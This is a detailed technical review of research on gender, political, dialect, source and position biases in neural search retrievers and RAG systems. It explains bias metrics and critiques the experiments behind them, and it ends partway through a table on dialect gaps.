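The shares are fractions of the document's gender words. A document with six female words and four male words scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a document with words of only one gender scores 0. Documents with no gender words score 1, and so do those with only one, because a single word may be noise. The word lists here are longer, with 158 entries per gender, including common first names.

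NFaiRR adds up the neutrality scores of the results, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the total by the highest that any reordering of the candidates could achieve. In the three-result example, the neutrality scores are 0, 1 and 1 if the male-only passage has at least two male words and the mixed one is evenly balanced. With position weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, the total is 1.13. If the candidates include at least three fully neutral passages, the highest possible total is 2.13 and NFaiRR is 0.53.

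The two measures can disagree. If the male-only passage in the example were female-only, NFaiRR would still be 0.53, but Rank Bias would change from 0.33 to −0.33. A list that alternates between male-only and female-only passages has a perfectly balanced Rank Bias of 0 over an even number of results, but its NFaiRR is also 0, the worst possible score.

NFaiRR has the advantage that its scores can be compared with chance. Rekabsaz and colleagues calculate the average score the same candidates would get in random order, which depends on the documents and not the ranker.

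### Holding the text fixed

Neither measure takes relevance into account. Testing whether a model prefers one gender requires comparing equally relevant documents, and *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022) provides a test set for this purpose. It has 118 gender-neutral queries on seven themes where stereotypes are common, including careers, child care and physical ability. Each query comes with one relevant and one non-relevant document, each in male, female and neutral versions, for a total of 708 documents.

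For the query "how to become ceo", the relevant document is a short text about what enables some men to become CEOs. Other versions of the document replace "men" with "women" or "people" and are otherwise the same. A model with no gender preference would give the male and female versions the same score.

Two reviewers also labeled each query with the gender they expected it to be stereotypically associated with, for example female for "how to easily clean at home". Researchers can use these labels to check whether a model's preferences follow stereotypes or favor one gender overall. The set is small, and one person with a Western background wrote all the queries. The neutral version isn't always a fair comparison, because a word like "partner" may also appear in the query, and the match can raise the score.

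### The 2020 experiment

Rekabsaz and Schedl used their measures to compare BM25 with six neural rerankers trained on MS MARCO. Four were older designs (KNRM, ConvKNRM, MatchPyramid and PACRR), and two were fine-tuned versions of BERT. All six reordered passages that BM25 had retrieved.

For each of the seven models, the researchers took the 500 test queries with the most male results and the 500 with the most female results, which gave 3,924 queries after they removed duplicates. Three crowd workers classified each query by gender, and the experiment used the 1,765 they judged non-gendered, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect".

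All seven models skewed male. The neural models had higher bias scores than BM25 in 92 of 96 comparisons across both measures, both kinds of magnitude and four list lengths. The BERT models had the highest scores overall, though PACRR matched the higher-scoring BERT model on count-based Rank Bias for the top ten.

The Boolean scores are the easiest to interpret. BM25's Rank Bias for the top ten was 0.039, which means an average top ten had 0.39 more passages with male words than with female words. BERT-Base, the smaller BERT model, scored 0.056, a difference of 0.56 passages. Replacing BM25 with BERT-Base therefore increased this difference by about one passage for every six searches.

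The researchers also trained each of the four older models twice, once starting from random word vectors and once from GloVe, a public set of pretrained vectors. GloVe increased the skew or left it unchanged in 53 of 64 comparisons. The labels and model design stayed the same, which suggests that some of the skew comes from pretraining text.

The experiment cannot show whether the models prefer passages about men. Rank Bias does not correct for any imbalance in the collection itself. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge this but argue that it does not affect comparisons between models searching the same collection. That argument works only if the models return equally relevant passages, but BERT-Base had an MRR of 0.342 and BM25 only 0.192. If good answers mention men more often than poor answers do, a better ranker will return more passages about men even if it has no preference for them. The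 GloVe comparison has the same weakness, since the pretrained vectors also raised PACRR's MRR from 0.228 to 0.242.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of BERT's pretraining from that of the relevance labels. Because the researchers chose queries with unusually skewed results, the average skew on ordinary queries may be quite different.

### Later results with the same models

Studies have not consistently found that neural rankers show more gender bias than BM25. For their 2021 study, Rekabsaz and colleagues kept the 215 of the 1,765 queries for which they thought gender bias in the results would be socially harmful, such as "how important is a governor?". On these queries, BM25 had a lower fairness score (NFaiRR) than any of the neural models, and two small BERT models had the highest scores before any debiasing.

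In *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) reran the 2020 test on the original 1,765 queries and also tested a new ranker with an adjustable gender setting. With that setting off, the ranker's Rank Bias was almost the same as BM25's, but its MRR@10 was much better (0.334 versus 0.194).

| Ranker | Rank Bias, 2020 | Rank Bias, 2025 | NFaiRR, 2021 |
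|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.786 |
| KNRM | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.833 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.813 |
| PACRR | 0.043 | 0.062 | not tested |
| ConvKNRM | 0.045 | 0.064 | 0.842 |
| BERT (different sizes) | 0.052–0.056 | not tested | 0.852–0.854 |
| New 2025 ranker, unadjusted | not tested | 0.047 | not tested |

All scores are for the top ten results, and the Rank Bias scores use Boolean magnitudes. A higher Rank Bias means more male vocabulary, while a higher NFaiRR means more neutral results. Afzali and colleagues write the Rank Bias formula as female minus male, but their positive scores presumably mean a male skew, as in 2020.

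The reversal between 2020 and 2021 has several possible causes. The queries and BERT models were different. NFaiRR also does not distinguish bias toward men from bias toward women, so a ranker could return fewer gendered passages overall while the remaining ones were more often about men. Rekabsaz and colleagues attributed BM25's low score to noisier results.

All the models in the 2021 study also scored well below 0.948, the score the same candidates would get in random order. A likely explanation is that the passages that best match a query about governors tend to discuss actual governors, and so contain words like "he" more often than lower-ranked passages. Learned bias is a less likely explanation, because BM25, which isn't trained, had one of the lowest scores.

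The results depend heavily on the choice of queries. Rekabsaz and colleagues also tested 30 queries from a standard 2019 evaluation that had not been selected for skewed results. On these, all the models scored between 0.967 and 0.988, and random order scored 0.987.

The researchers also partly checked the labels by moving the passages labelled relevant to the top of each ranking and measuring NFaiRR again. On the 215 queries, this raised BM25's score by 0.023 and the BERT models' scores by 0.006, so the labelled passages were slightly more neutral than the ones the rankers had put first. On the 30 queries, the scores fell. These results don't suggest that the labels consistently reward gendered passages, although NFaiRR could miss a preference for male over female ones.

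### Word lists and language-model judges

All these scores depend on counting words, which often misses what a passage is about. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage about a nine-year-old boy who comes to a clinic with "his mother". The passage contains equal numbers of male and female words, so the NFaiRR formula treats it as neutral, even though the patient is male.

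Mousavian and colleagues propose having a language model read each passage and label it male, female or neutral. They collected human labels for 893 MS MARCO passages and measured how well several methods agreed with those labels, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The word-count method scored 0.39, and the best language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 0.57. The difference was much larger on Grep-BiasIR, where word counts scored 0.27 and GPT-4o scored 0.86.

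The word-count method's accuracy on Grep-BiasIR was only 57%. Together with its kappa, this implies that it labelled nearly all the neutral documents correctly but also labelled almost two thirds of the gendered ones neutral. One likely reason is that the documents are short, and the method treats a document with only one gender word as neutral.

Language models do not always do better than word lists. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's kappa on the MS MARCO passages was 0.33, lower than that of the word lists, and it rose to 0.46 only when the prompt asked for reasoning. The human annotators agreed with each other only moderately. A model's accuracy can also differ by gender. On Grep-BiasIR documents with gender stereotypes, Mixtral, another language model, correctly judged 76% of those about men and 63% of those about women. A measure that misses more female passages than male ones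 will overstate a male skew.

To score a ranking with these labels, Mousavian and colleagues define exposure as a group's share of the results, with more weight for higher positions. Their metric, CWEx, rewards neutral exposure and penalises the gap between male and female exposure:

CWEx = α × neutral exposure − (1 − α) × |male exposure − female exposure|

The operator sets α between 0 and 1, according to how much neutrality matters compared with balance.

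They then remeasured BM25 and three BERT-type rerankers with human labels. On 20 of the 1,765 queries from 2020, the gap between male and female exposure was 0.035 for BM25, 0.034 for MiniLM, 0.012 for TinyBERT and 0.009 for BERT-Large. On 20 of the 215 socially sensitive queries, only TinyBERT had a larger gap than BM25. These samples are too small to rank the models reliably, but they do not support the idea that neural rerankers generally make the imbalance worse.

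### Current embedding models

There is little evidence on newer dense retrievers. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) tested GTE-base, an embedding model with 109 million parameters. The researchers wrote 145 test questions that either a man or a woman could answer, such as a request for a famous athlete who has broken several records. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the top passage from a Wikipedia-based collection was about a man or a woman. On a scale from −1 (always male) to +1 (always female), GTE-base scored −0.25.

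Kim and colleagues say that this score combines the model's preferences with the contents of the collection. On a separate validation collection, GTE-base scored −0.52, so the collection may account for much of the skew.

Grep-BiasIR avoids this problem because the documents differ only in their gender words. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) ran it on five dense retrievers in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, as the first step in tracing where gender differences in scores arise inside the models. Many documents got almost the same score in their neutral, male and female versions. Where the scores differed, all five models tended to score the neutral version above the gendered ones and the male version above the female one.

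This is better evidence of a learned preference than any of the Rank Bias results, because the male and female versions are equally relevant and the queries are neutral. The lower scores for gendered versions are harder to interpret, because in some of the largest cases the query also contained the neutral word. The five models are also small and use BERT-family backbones. Nobody seems to have published Grep-BiasIR results for the much larger embedding models now built from general-purpose language models.

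In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) measured the gender associations of about 100,000 English words and phrases in the vectors of 12 models, including newer ones such as OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. They did not test rankings. In every model, abstract terms were more strongly associated with men and concrete terms with women. The average correlation was 0.17, so gender association accounts for only about 3% of the variation in how abstract a term is.

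Individual texts also carry a strong gender signal. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) reports that a classifier could predict a person's gender from the text-embedding-3-large vector of their biography with 99.5% accuracy. Accuracy was still 80% after explicit gender words were removed. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes similarly accurate predictions from university applications. A model trained on such vectors with biased labels can therefore easily learn the bias.

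But vectors can encode gender without making a retriever favor one gender in its rankings, and the experiment by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues shows that this encoding need not cause a performance gap either. A retriever also needs some information about gender to answer a question about a particular woman.

Bias scores based on the vectors can also be unstable. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) compared biographies of men and women in the same profession and found that one kind of fine-tuning reduced their average similarity from 0.78 to 0.60, which looked like a large increase in bias. When Yadav shifted all the vectors so that their average was zero, the difference was no longer stable and in some cases reversed.

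## Experiments that trace learned preferences to their source

Researchers look for the source of a learned preference by changing one thing, such as the wording of the training documents, and keeping everything else the same. The best-controlled experiments deal with the style of a text and the position of the answer, and only a few experiments deal with gender.

### A preference for machine-written text

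In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that neural retrievers tend to rank text written by a language model above human text with the same meaning, a tendency they named source bias. They had a language model rewrite each document in a test collection, put both versions in one index and checked which one ranked higher. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports no such regular pattern in retrievers that only match words. One worry is that search engines will rank fluent but less reliable text above human writing.

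Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, called source bias "an inherent issue" in retrievers built on pretrained language models. They attributed it to perplexity, which measures how hard it is for a language model to predict the words of a text. Language models mostly choose likely words, so the text they write has low perplexity. Wang and colleagues argued mathematically, for a simplified model, that learning to predict missing words and learning to retrieve change a model's weights in similar directions. A retriever would then score predictable text as more relevant.

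To test this, they had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several sampling temperatures. Sampling temperature controls how often a language model picks unlikely words, and is separate from the temperature in the retriever's training loss. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text (lower perplexity), which the retriever ANCE scored higher. The correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 on all three collections, but it was calculated from averages for whole sets of rewrites, so the link could still be weak for individual documents.

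They also estimated the effect of perplexity with a regression that used the source of each text, human or machine, to isolate differences in perplexity. Ten of the 18 combinations of retriever and collection showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction. With only two sources, however, the estimate reduces to a ratio of averages:

effect = (machine score − human score) / (machine perplexity − human perplexity)

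This attributes the whole difference in scores to perplexity, even if the retriever is responding to another property of machine-generated text, such as its length.

### Before and after training on MS MARCO

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced source bias in four retrievers from the original work. All four had trained on MS MARCO, the dataset of labelled Bing questions, so Xion and Nejdl compared Contriever, E5 and two versions of AugTriever before and after training on it. These models first learn from text pairs that need no human relevance labels, such as two passages from the same document.

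The comparison used two collections in which every document has a human version and a Llama 2 rewrite. SciFact has 300 test queries and 5,183 scientific documents, while NQ320K has 7,830 Google questions and 109,739 documents. For each list of results, Xion and Nejdl calculated the ranking measure nDCG twice, first counting only the human versions as relevant and then only the machine versions. Relative Delta compares the two scores:

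Relative Delta = 100 × (human nDCG − machine nDCG) / average of the two

Positive values mean a preference for human text, and the range is −200 to +200. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the sum, but the reported values match division by the average.)

When only the top result counts, nDCG is the share of queries for which the given version of the right document ranks first. Before training on MS MARCO, Contriever ranked the human version of the right document first for 83 SciFact queries and the machine version first for 68. The difference, 15, is 19.9% of the average, 75.5, so Relative Delta is +19.9. After training, the counts were 72 and 93, which gives −25.5.

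| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever (Hybrid-TQGen+) | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever (Hybrid-All) | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

All scores are Relative Delta for the top result. Contriever's gaps of 15 and 21 queries on SciFact are small enough to be chance, but its gaps on NQ320K, about 300 queries before and 500 after, are too large to be.

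The retrievers had no common preference before they trained on MS MARCO, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the bias is inherent in pretrained models. After training, seven of the eight scores favoured machine text. Three of the eight had moved away from machine text, because those retrievers had favoured it even more strongly before, although Xion and Nejdl describe the change as a consistent shift towards it. Training on MS MARCO seems to replace whatever preference a retriever already has, usually with a preference for machine text.

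The Contriever comparison is the most reliable of these, because Xion and Nejdl used a public version already trained on MS MARCO. They trained the other three models themselves, and these became much less accurate. E5 put the right document first, in either version, for 53% of NQ320K questions before this training and 25% after. One AugTriever model fell from 46% to 10% on SciFact. At such low accuracy, Relative Delta exaggerates small gaps. The score of −75.9, for example, comes from 9 queries where the human version ranked first and 20 where the machine version did. The finished public version of E5, whose training data includes MS MARCO, is accurate and also favours machine text, with scores of −22.7 and −29.4.

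Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger study of 13 retrievers and 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 pairings of retriever and collection, although not every difference was statistically significant. Results varied for general-purpose embedding models and for retrievers trained without labels. After the researchers fine-tuned three retrievers from this last group on MS MARCO, 38 of 42 scores favoured machine text. Here too, a few scores had favoured it more strongly before fine-tuning.

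Length could have skewed these comparisons, since the machine rewrites are often shorter and dense retrievers tend to favour short documents. So Huang and colleagues lengthened the rewrites without changing their meaning. The retrievers trained on labels still preferred the machine versions, though the size of the preference changed.

### What the retrievers pick up on

Xion and Nejdl also trained each retriever on a single collection's questions with either the human documents or their Llama 2 rewrites. On NQ320K, Contriever scored +96.4 after training on human text and −49.7 after training on the rewrites. In all eight comparisons, covering four retrievers and two collections, the model trained on rewrites favoured machine text more than the model trained on human text. This is the clearest evidence that training text can set such a preference, because only the wording of the documents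 changed.

The training loss does not obviously explain the result. It rewards features that separate positives from negatives, but if a language model wrote all the training documents, both have the same machine style. Familiarity may partly explain the result. NQ320K's training and test questions share the same documents, so the retriever had already trained on one version of some passages in the test index but not on the other. A test on entirely new documents would show how much of the effect is a general preference for a style.

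For MS MARCO, the training loss offers an explanation for the preference for machine text, because the labelled passages are more fluent on average than the rest of the collection. Huang and colleagues tested this by training BERT retrievers on MS MARCO and changing only the negatives. In one version, each query's negatives were passages labelled relevant to other queries, so positives and negatives came from the same fluent pool. Machine text then took about 51% of the top five places, counting higher ranks more heavily. Its share rose to about 55% when the researchers added hard negatives mined from the whole collection, and slightly higher when they used only those hard negatives.

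Besides differing in fluency, the hard negatives are more difficult than the other negatives to tell from the right answer, and some are good answers that nobody labelled. The retriever trained without hard negatives was also less accurate. Huang and colleagues therefore call relevance labels a plausible contributor to source bias, but not its only cause.

They also found that, in the vector space, the average step from a negative to a labelled positive points partly the same way as the average step from a human passage to its machine rewrite. The alignment is well above what random directions would produce, but that level is low in 768 dimensions, where a cosine similarity of only about 0.11 already exceeds it.

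Perplexity could still matter as a property of the training data, since labelled passages in MS MARCO have lower perplexity than the others. But Huang and colleagues found that it correlates only very weakly with the scores of individual documents. The correlations were between −0.021 and −0.033 over 57.6 million query-document pairs, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

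Xion and Nejdl attached BERT's word-prediction layer to the retriever's encoder and used the combination to calculate the perplexity of each document's two versions. If Wang and colleagues' explanation were right, the version with lower perplexity should usually get the higher relevance score. This happened in only 42.2% of SciFact pairs for the original Contriever and 46.1% after training on MS MARCO, both below the 50% expected by chance.

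These results weaken the perplexity explanation without ruling it out. BERT's prediction layer fits BERT's original encoder, but retrieval training changes the encoder. If the layer fits the changed encoder poorly, the perplexity measurements would be noisy, and noise alone would push the agreement towards 50%.

### Moving the answer within the document

The position experiment by Yu and colleagues controlled the training data more tightly. Eight backbones came to favour whichever third of a document contained the answers in their training examples. To check that each answer was in the intended third, the researchers had three rerankers score the thirds separately and kept a query only if every reranker scored the intended third highest by a clear margin. This left about 481,000 of 2.9 million generated queries. In a separate check by a language model, 90% of these had an answer only in the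 intended third. The researchers then cut the training sets to equal sizes with the same mix of document lengths.

They also moved the same piece of evidence to ten different positions in MS MARCO documents without changing the rest of the text. For two of the models, training on beginnings made the similarity between query and document highest when the evidence was in the first position, and training on endings made it highest when the evidence was in the ninth. The models were therefore responding to location and not just to differences between the generated queries.

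In another test, Yu and colleagues removed BERT's access to word order by setting its position vectors to zero and keeping them there during training. Skewed training data then produced almost no preference for early or late answers, but the model could still retrieve, with an nDCG@10 between 0.39 and 0.47. The preference therefore needed both skewed data and a way for the model to represent position. Similarly, a retriever can learn to prefer documents about men only if its vectors distinguish them from documents about women, which they usually do.

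These experiments show that training data can set a preference for style or layout, but not that ordinary relevance labels teach retrievers to favour one group of people. The skews in the position experiment were also total, because every answer in a skewed set was in the same third. Gender differences between relevant and non-relevant web passages are probably much smaller, and many passages do not mention anyone's gender.

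### Planting a gender preference

Kim and colleagues came closer to testing a social preference by deliberately training one into a retriever. They fine-tuned 120 versions of the embedding model GTE-base, 60 for gender and 60 for politics. For gender, they wrote 172 training questions whose answer could be either a man or a woman and collected relevant passages from existing datasets, using those about women as positives and those about men as negatives. The 60 gender versions differed in how long and how fast they trained and in how much of the model could change.

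On a validation collection, the bias score rose from −0.52 before training to +1.00 in the most heavily altered versions, whose top passages were all about women. Training on fewer than 200 questions with one-sided labels can therefore reverse a retriever's gender preference. Ordinary training labels are far less one-sided, so this result does not explain GTE-base's original score of −0.52.

GPT-4o wrote the validation collection with two passages about men and two about women for each question, so unequal numbers cannot explain why GTE-base's starting score favoured men. The model may have learned to prefer passages about men, or GPT-4o's examples of men may have fitted the questions better. Because the passages describe different people, the comparison is less strict than one between two versions of the same text.

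### From biased retrieval to biased answers

Kim and colleagues also measured bias at four points in a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, using the same score at each point. A text scores +1 if it gives information about a woman but no man, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if it mentions both or neither.

Corpus bias is the average score of all the documents in the index. Embedder bias, E, is the average score of the top passage for each question, so it also depends on the corpus. L is the average score of the language model's answers when it gets no passage, and R is the average when it does. The proposed relation between them is:

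R = s·E + L + noise

The sensitivity, s, is how much the bias of the answers changes when embedder bias changes by one unit. At s = 0, the choice of passage does not affect the gender balance of the answers. The noise term covers other influences, such as poor or irrelevant passages.

To test the relation, Kim and colleagues connected 20 of the gender-tuned embedders to each of six language models. The points for each language model fell roughly on a straight line. For the smallest Llama 3.1 model (8 billion parameters), L was −0.52. With the original GTE-base as the embedder, E was −0.25 and R was −0.62. The answers became neutral (R = 0) only when E reached +0.38.

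Between those two points, R rose by 0.62 and E by 0.63, so the line's slope, s, is about 0.98. At E = 0, R is therefore 0 − 0.98 × 0.38, or about −0.37. Because the prompt asked for one name, −0.37 means that about 69% of the answers would name a man with a neutral embedder. The remaining 0.15 between −0.37 and L is part of the noise term.

A neutral embedder score can mean that half the passages are about men and half about women, or that none of them favors either gender. In the second case, the language model's answer depends on its own bias. For example, if a quarter of the top passages mention only men and the rest mention both genders or neither, the embedder score E is −0.25. If the language model names a man after reading a passage about men and otherwise answers as it would without a passage, R is −0.25 + 0.75 × (−0.52), or −0.64. This is close to the measured −0.62, although the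 mix of passages is invented. The example shows how answers can be more skewed than either the embedder or the language model alone.

Larger language models had the same problem. The versions with 70 and 405 billion parameters needed embedder scores of +0.34 and +0.32 to give neutral answers. On political questions, most of the models were less sensitive to what the embedder retrieved. All these figures are for a single retrieved passage, but many RAG systems supply several.

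### Removing gender from the vectors

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues edited the vectors without changing the trained weights. They trained 25 copies of Contriever, each from a different BERT model, and excluded one from the analysis because it behaved very unusually. A separate classifier could recover a person's gender from the vectors of biographies more easily than their occupation. Retrieval training made gender between 9% and 47% easier to recover than it was from the original BERT models.

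To remove gender information, the researchers repeatedly trained a linear classifier to predict gender and deleted the directions in the vector space that it relied on. They applied the same deletion to queries and documents before calculating the scores. Afterward, their measure of how easily a classifier can recover gender was 1.4, where 1 means that no gender information is left.

They then tested the edited vectors on real Google questions about people, which they had labelled male, female or neutral. One question labelled female was about the first female prime minister of Finland. Accuracy fell by about five points on the gendered questions and stayed the same on the neutral ones. The retrievers had therefore been using gender when the question called for it. But accuracy fell equally for male and female questions, so the gap between them did not change.

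Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore attributed the gap to the queries or the documents. For example, articles about women may be less informative, or questions about women may be harder. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found a similar gap with BM25, a formula with no learned weights, which supports this explanation.

The experiment does not rule out that training may have made the encoder represent articles about women less accurately in general, which deleting the gender directions would not repair. Because this deletion is a linear method, it can also miss gender information that the vectors encode nonlinearly.

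### Following gender through the model

Chen and colleagues examined the internal values of five dense retrievers to see how gendered words change a document's score. They used the Grep-BiasIR dataset, which pairs gender-neutral queries with male, female and neutral versions of the same text. In their first method, activation patching, they ran the model on two versions and saved its internal values. They then reran it on the lower-scoring version, replaced one internal value with the saved one from the other version, and measured how much the score changed.

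The effect was already present before the model's first layer, in the vectors that represent the gendered words. This is almost inevitable, because the two versions differ only in those words. The effect's route through the later layers is more informative. The researchers used path patching, which follows an effect from one component to another, and traced it to a few attention heads, which move information between words. In the retrievers built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, five heads in the last two of six layers were important. In a retriever built on MiniLM, the effect was spread over more heads.

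To confirm that these heads matter, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over all documents. Score differences shrank, especially between male and female versions. The largest differences between neutral and gendered versions did not shrink, because in those cases the neutral word also matched a word in the query.

The same heads also give more attention to words that match the query in relevant documents than in non-relevant ones. A dense retriever encodes each document separately from the query, so the heads cannot be comparing the two texts. They presumably pick out the words that best identify the document's topic. Switching them off could therefore make the search less accurate as well as less sensitive to gender.

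The results of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues and Chen and colleagues need not conflict, because the two teams measured different things. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether a retriever finds the right answer as often for questions about women as for questions about men, and found that gender information made no difference to the gap. Chen and colleagues tested whether a retriever gives equal scores to two equally relevant documents when gender should not matter, and found that gender information changed the scores. A retriever can score the male version of a text about becoming a CEO slightly higher and also find articles about female prime ministers less reliably because those articles are worse. Neither team ran the other's test. Deleting the gender directions would probably shrink the score differences on Grep-BiasIR, even though it did not close the accuracy gap.

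### Evidence for each route

Pretraining text, retrieval training data and the index can all affect a ranking, but the kind of evidence differs for each. For pretraining, it is mostly indirect. Chen and colleagues found that three DistilBERT retrievers relied on the same two last-layer attention heads for gender information, even though one had trained on a different dataset. The BERT retriever relied on the same-numbered heads in its own last layer. DistilBERT's developers initialized it with some of BERT's layers, so the models' use of these heads for gender probably dates from pretraining. This does not show where their preference for male over female versions comes from.

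Retrieval training adds much stronger position preferences than pretraining leaves. In ModernBERT-base, one of the encoders that Yu and colleagues tested, the similarity between the whole document and each of its ten segments varied by 0.032 before retrieval training and by 0.259 after training on documents with the answer at the beginning. None of these studies made the same comparison for gender.

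When researchers changed the retrieval training data, learned preferences for style and position changed too, which is direct evidence that the data influences them. For gender, experiments with deliberately one-sided labels show that labels can create or reverse a preference, but how much the ordinary labels in MS MARCO contribute is still unknown.

The index is the easiest route to test because it can be varied without changing the embedder or the language model. Kim and colleagues built a small index with 176 documents about men and 176 about women, then varied the proportions. With the original GTE-base, the gender bias of the answers changed linearly with the bias of the index. The same was true of a version tuned to produce neutral answers, and small changes in the index left its answers close to neutral. The linear relation broke down only for an embedder that had deliberately been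 given a much stronger preference for passages about women.

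## Political lean, dialect and demographic groups in search results

A search query can reveal the searcher's politics or dialect, and documents differ in political slant and in the people and places they cover. Researchers have tested whether trained retrievers and rerankers respond to these differences. They found bias but did not trace it to particular training text.

The most detailed study of retrievers is *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (Tang, Deas and colleagues, 2026). It compares BM25 with five dense retrievers: the small BGE-large, three 8-billion-parameter models (Qwen3-Embedding, Llama-Nemotron and Octen-Embedding) and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

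### Political slant in the query

For the political test, the researchers used articles from AllSides, a news site that groups coverage of the same story from the left, centre and right. They kept only stories with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning articles, for a total of about 17,000 articles.

They then had GPT-5-mini read the centre article on each of 1,000 stories and list the angles it covered, such as economics or fairness. For each angle, the model wrote one query that a left-leaning reader might type and one that a right-leaning reader might type. This produced 3,723 pairs. In one pair on the fairness of a higher US minimum wage, the left-leaning query is about reducing inequality and the right-leaning one is about job losses.

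The lean of a list of k results is:

lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / k

A top ten with four right-leaning, three left-leaning and three centre articles has a lean of (4 − 3)/10 = 0.1. The gap for a pair of queries is the lean of the right-leaning query's results minus the lean of the left-leaning query's results. A positive gap means each query tends to return articles from its own side.

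Because the collection is balanced, neither side gets more results by having more articles. Some skew could remain, for example if the right-leaning articles were more detailed and matched both queries better. But this would raise the lean of both lists by about the same amount, so the subtraction would cancel it. The result therefore reflects how the retriever responds to the difference between the two queries.

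Tang and colleagues counted a pair only if both queries found another article on the right story. They also tested real questions from two Reddit forums, r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives. They used each post's title as the query and had two language models classify the writer's politics from the body. They kept the 2,552 questions on which the models agreed that the writer was liberal or conservative.

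| Retriever | Gap, paired queries | Same, after vocabulary control | Gap, Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.069 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.186 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.103 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.195 |

Every retriever favoured the query's own side in both tests, but the effect on the paired queries is small. Replacing one left-leaning article in the top ten results with a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2. A gap of 0.045 therefore equals one such replacement every four or five searches, and a gap of 0.023 equals one every nine.

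The Reddit gaps look much larger partly because they include only the articles that two language models judged relevant, often just one or two per search, so a single article can give a lean of +1 or −1. Over the full top ten, the dense retrievers' gaps were between 0.020 and 0.056, and BM25 had no significant gap. The Reddit questions also differ in topic, so the paired queries are a better test of the retriever itself.

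### Words or something deeper

The two sides use different words, so a retriever could produce these gaps just by matching words. To check this, Tang and colleagues scored each word by how much more often one side's queries used it, and added up the scores in each query. They then used a regression to estimate the gap for two queries with equal totals. For the paired queries, most of the gap remained for every retriever, and they concluded that the retrievers respond to more than surface vocabulary.

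BM25's result weakens that conclusion. BM25 matches only words, yet 0.038 of its 0.043 gap remained after the control. The control must therefore miss most of the effect of vocabulary, probably because two queries can have the same total and still contain words that match different articles. The dense retrievers may respond to something beyond words, but this test can't show it.

On the Reddit questions, the same control reduced the gaps for BGE-large and Qwen3, which were no longer statistically significant. The gaps for Llama-Nemotron and text-embedding-3-large remained significant whether the researchers counted all results or only the relevant ones.

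Tang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict a query's politics from the internal vectors of the four models with public weights. The probes scored about 85% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Most layers held more political information than the models' initial word vectors, which ignore context. The researchers say that encoding this information is a prerequisite for a deeper bias but doesn't prove that one exists.

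A dense retriever can match a query's politics only if the document vectors also contain political information, and the signal there may be weaker. In *PRISM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a classifier trained on vectors from AnglE, a general-purpose embedding model, correctly labelled the slant of only 48.4% of news articles in one dataset and 69.0% in another. Some errors may come from the labels, which rate the news outlet rather than the individual article.

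### Is matching the searcher's wording a bias?

Tang and colleagues accept that retrievers will be somewhat sensitive to a searcher's identity or outlook, because retrievers are supposed to return documents that resemble the query. But they argue that similarity alone does not predict which retrievers will be affected, or how strongly, and that anyone who defends this sensitivity as normal retrieval is assuming people need documents that share their identity or outlook. They do not object to all tailoring, since a patient's background can be medically relevant. For example, sickle cell disease is more common in some groups. They are concerned about results that systematically confirm the searcher's politics or give some searchers worse answers.

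The reply is less convincing for politics than for health, where a patient needs the same answer in any dialect. Asking how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate is different from asking how many people it would lift out of poverty, and the best article for one question may not be the best for the other. The political gaps are therefore not clear evidence of a learned preference between equally relevant documents, especially since BM25, which has no learned weights, has one of the largest gaps.

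### Dialect in health questions

Many Black Americans speak African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Tang and colleagues compared it with White Mainstream English (WME), their name for what people often call standard American English. They indexed 112,165 doctors' replies from HealthCareMagic, a website where patients ask medical questions. The correct result for each question was the reply the patient had originally received.

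In the controlled test, software rewrote each of 4,999 WME questions in AAL three times by changing grammar and spelling. A second test used real questions that a classifier had identified as AAL (647) or WME (659). The table shows the gap in mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is positive when WME questions did better. The last column shows how MRR changed when GPT-5-mini translated the real AAL questions into WME before the search.

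| Retriever | Gap, rewritten questions | Gap, real questions | Change after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.050 | 0.034 (not significant) | +0.032 |
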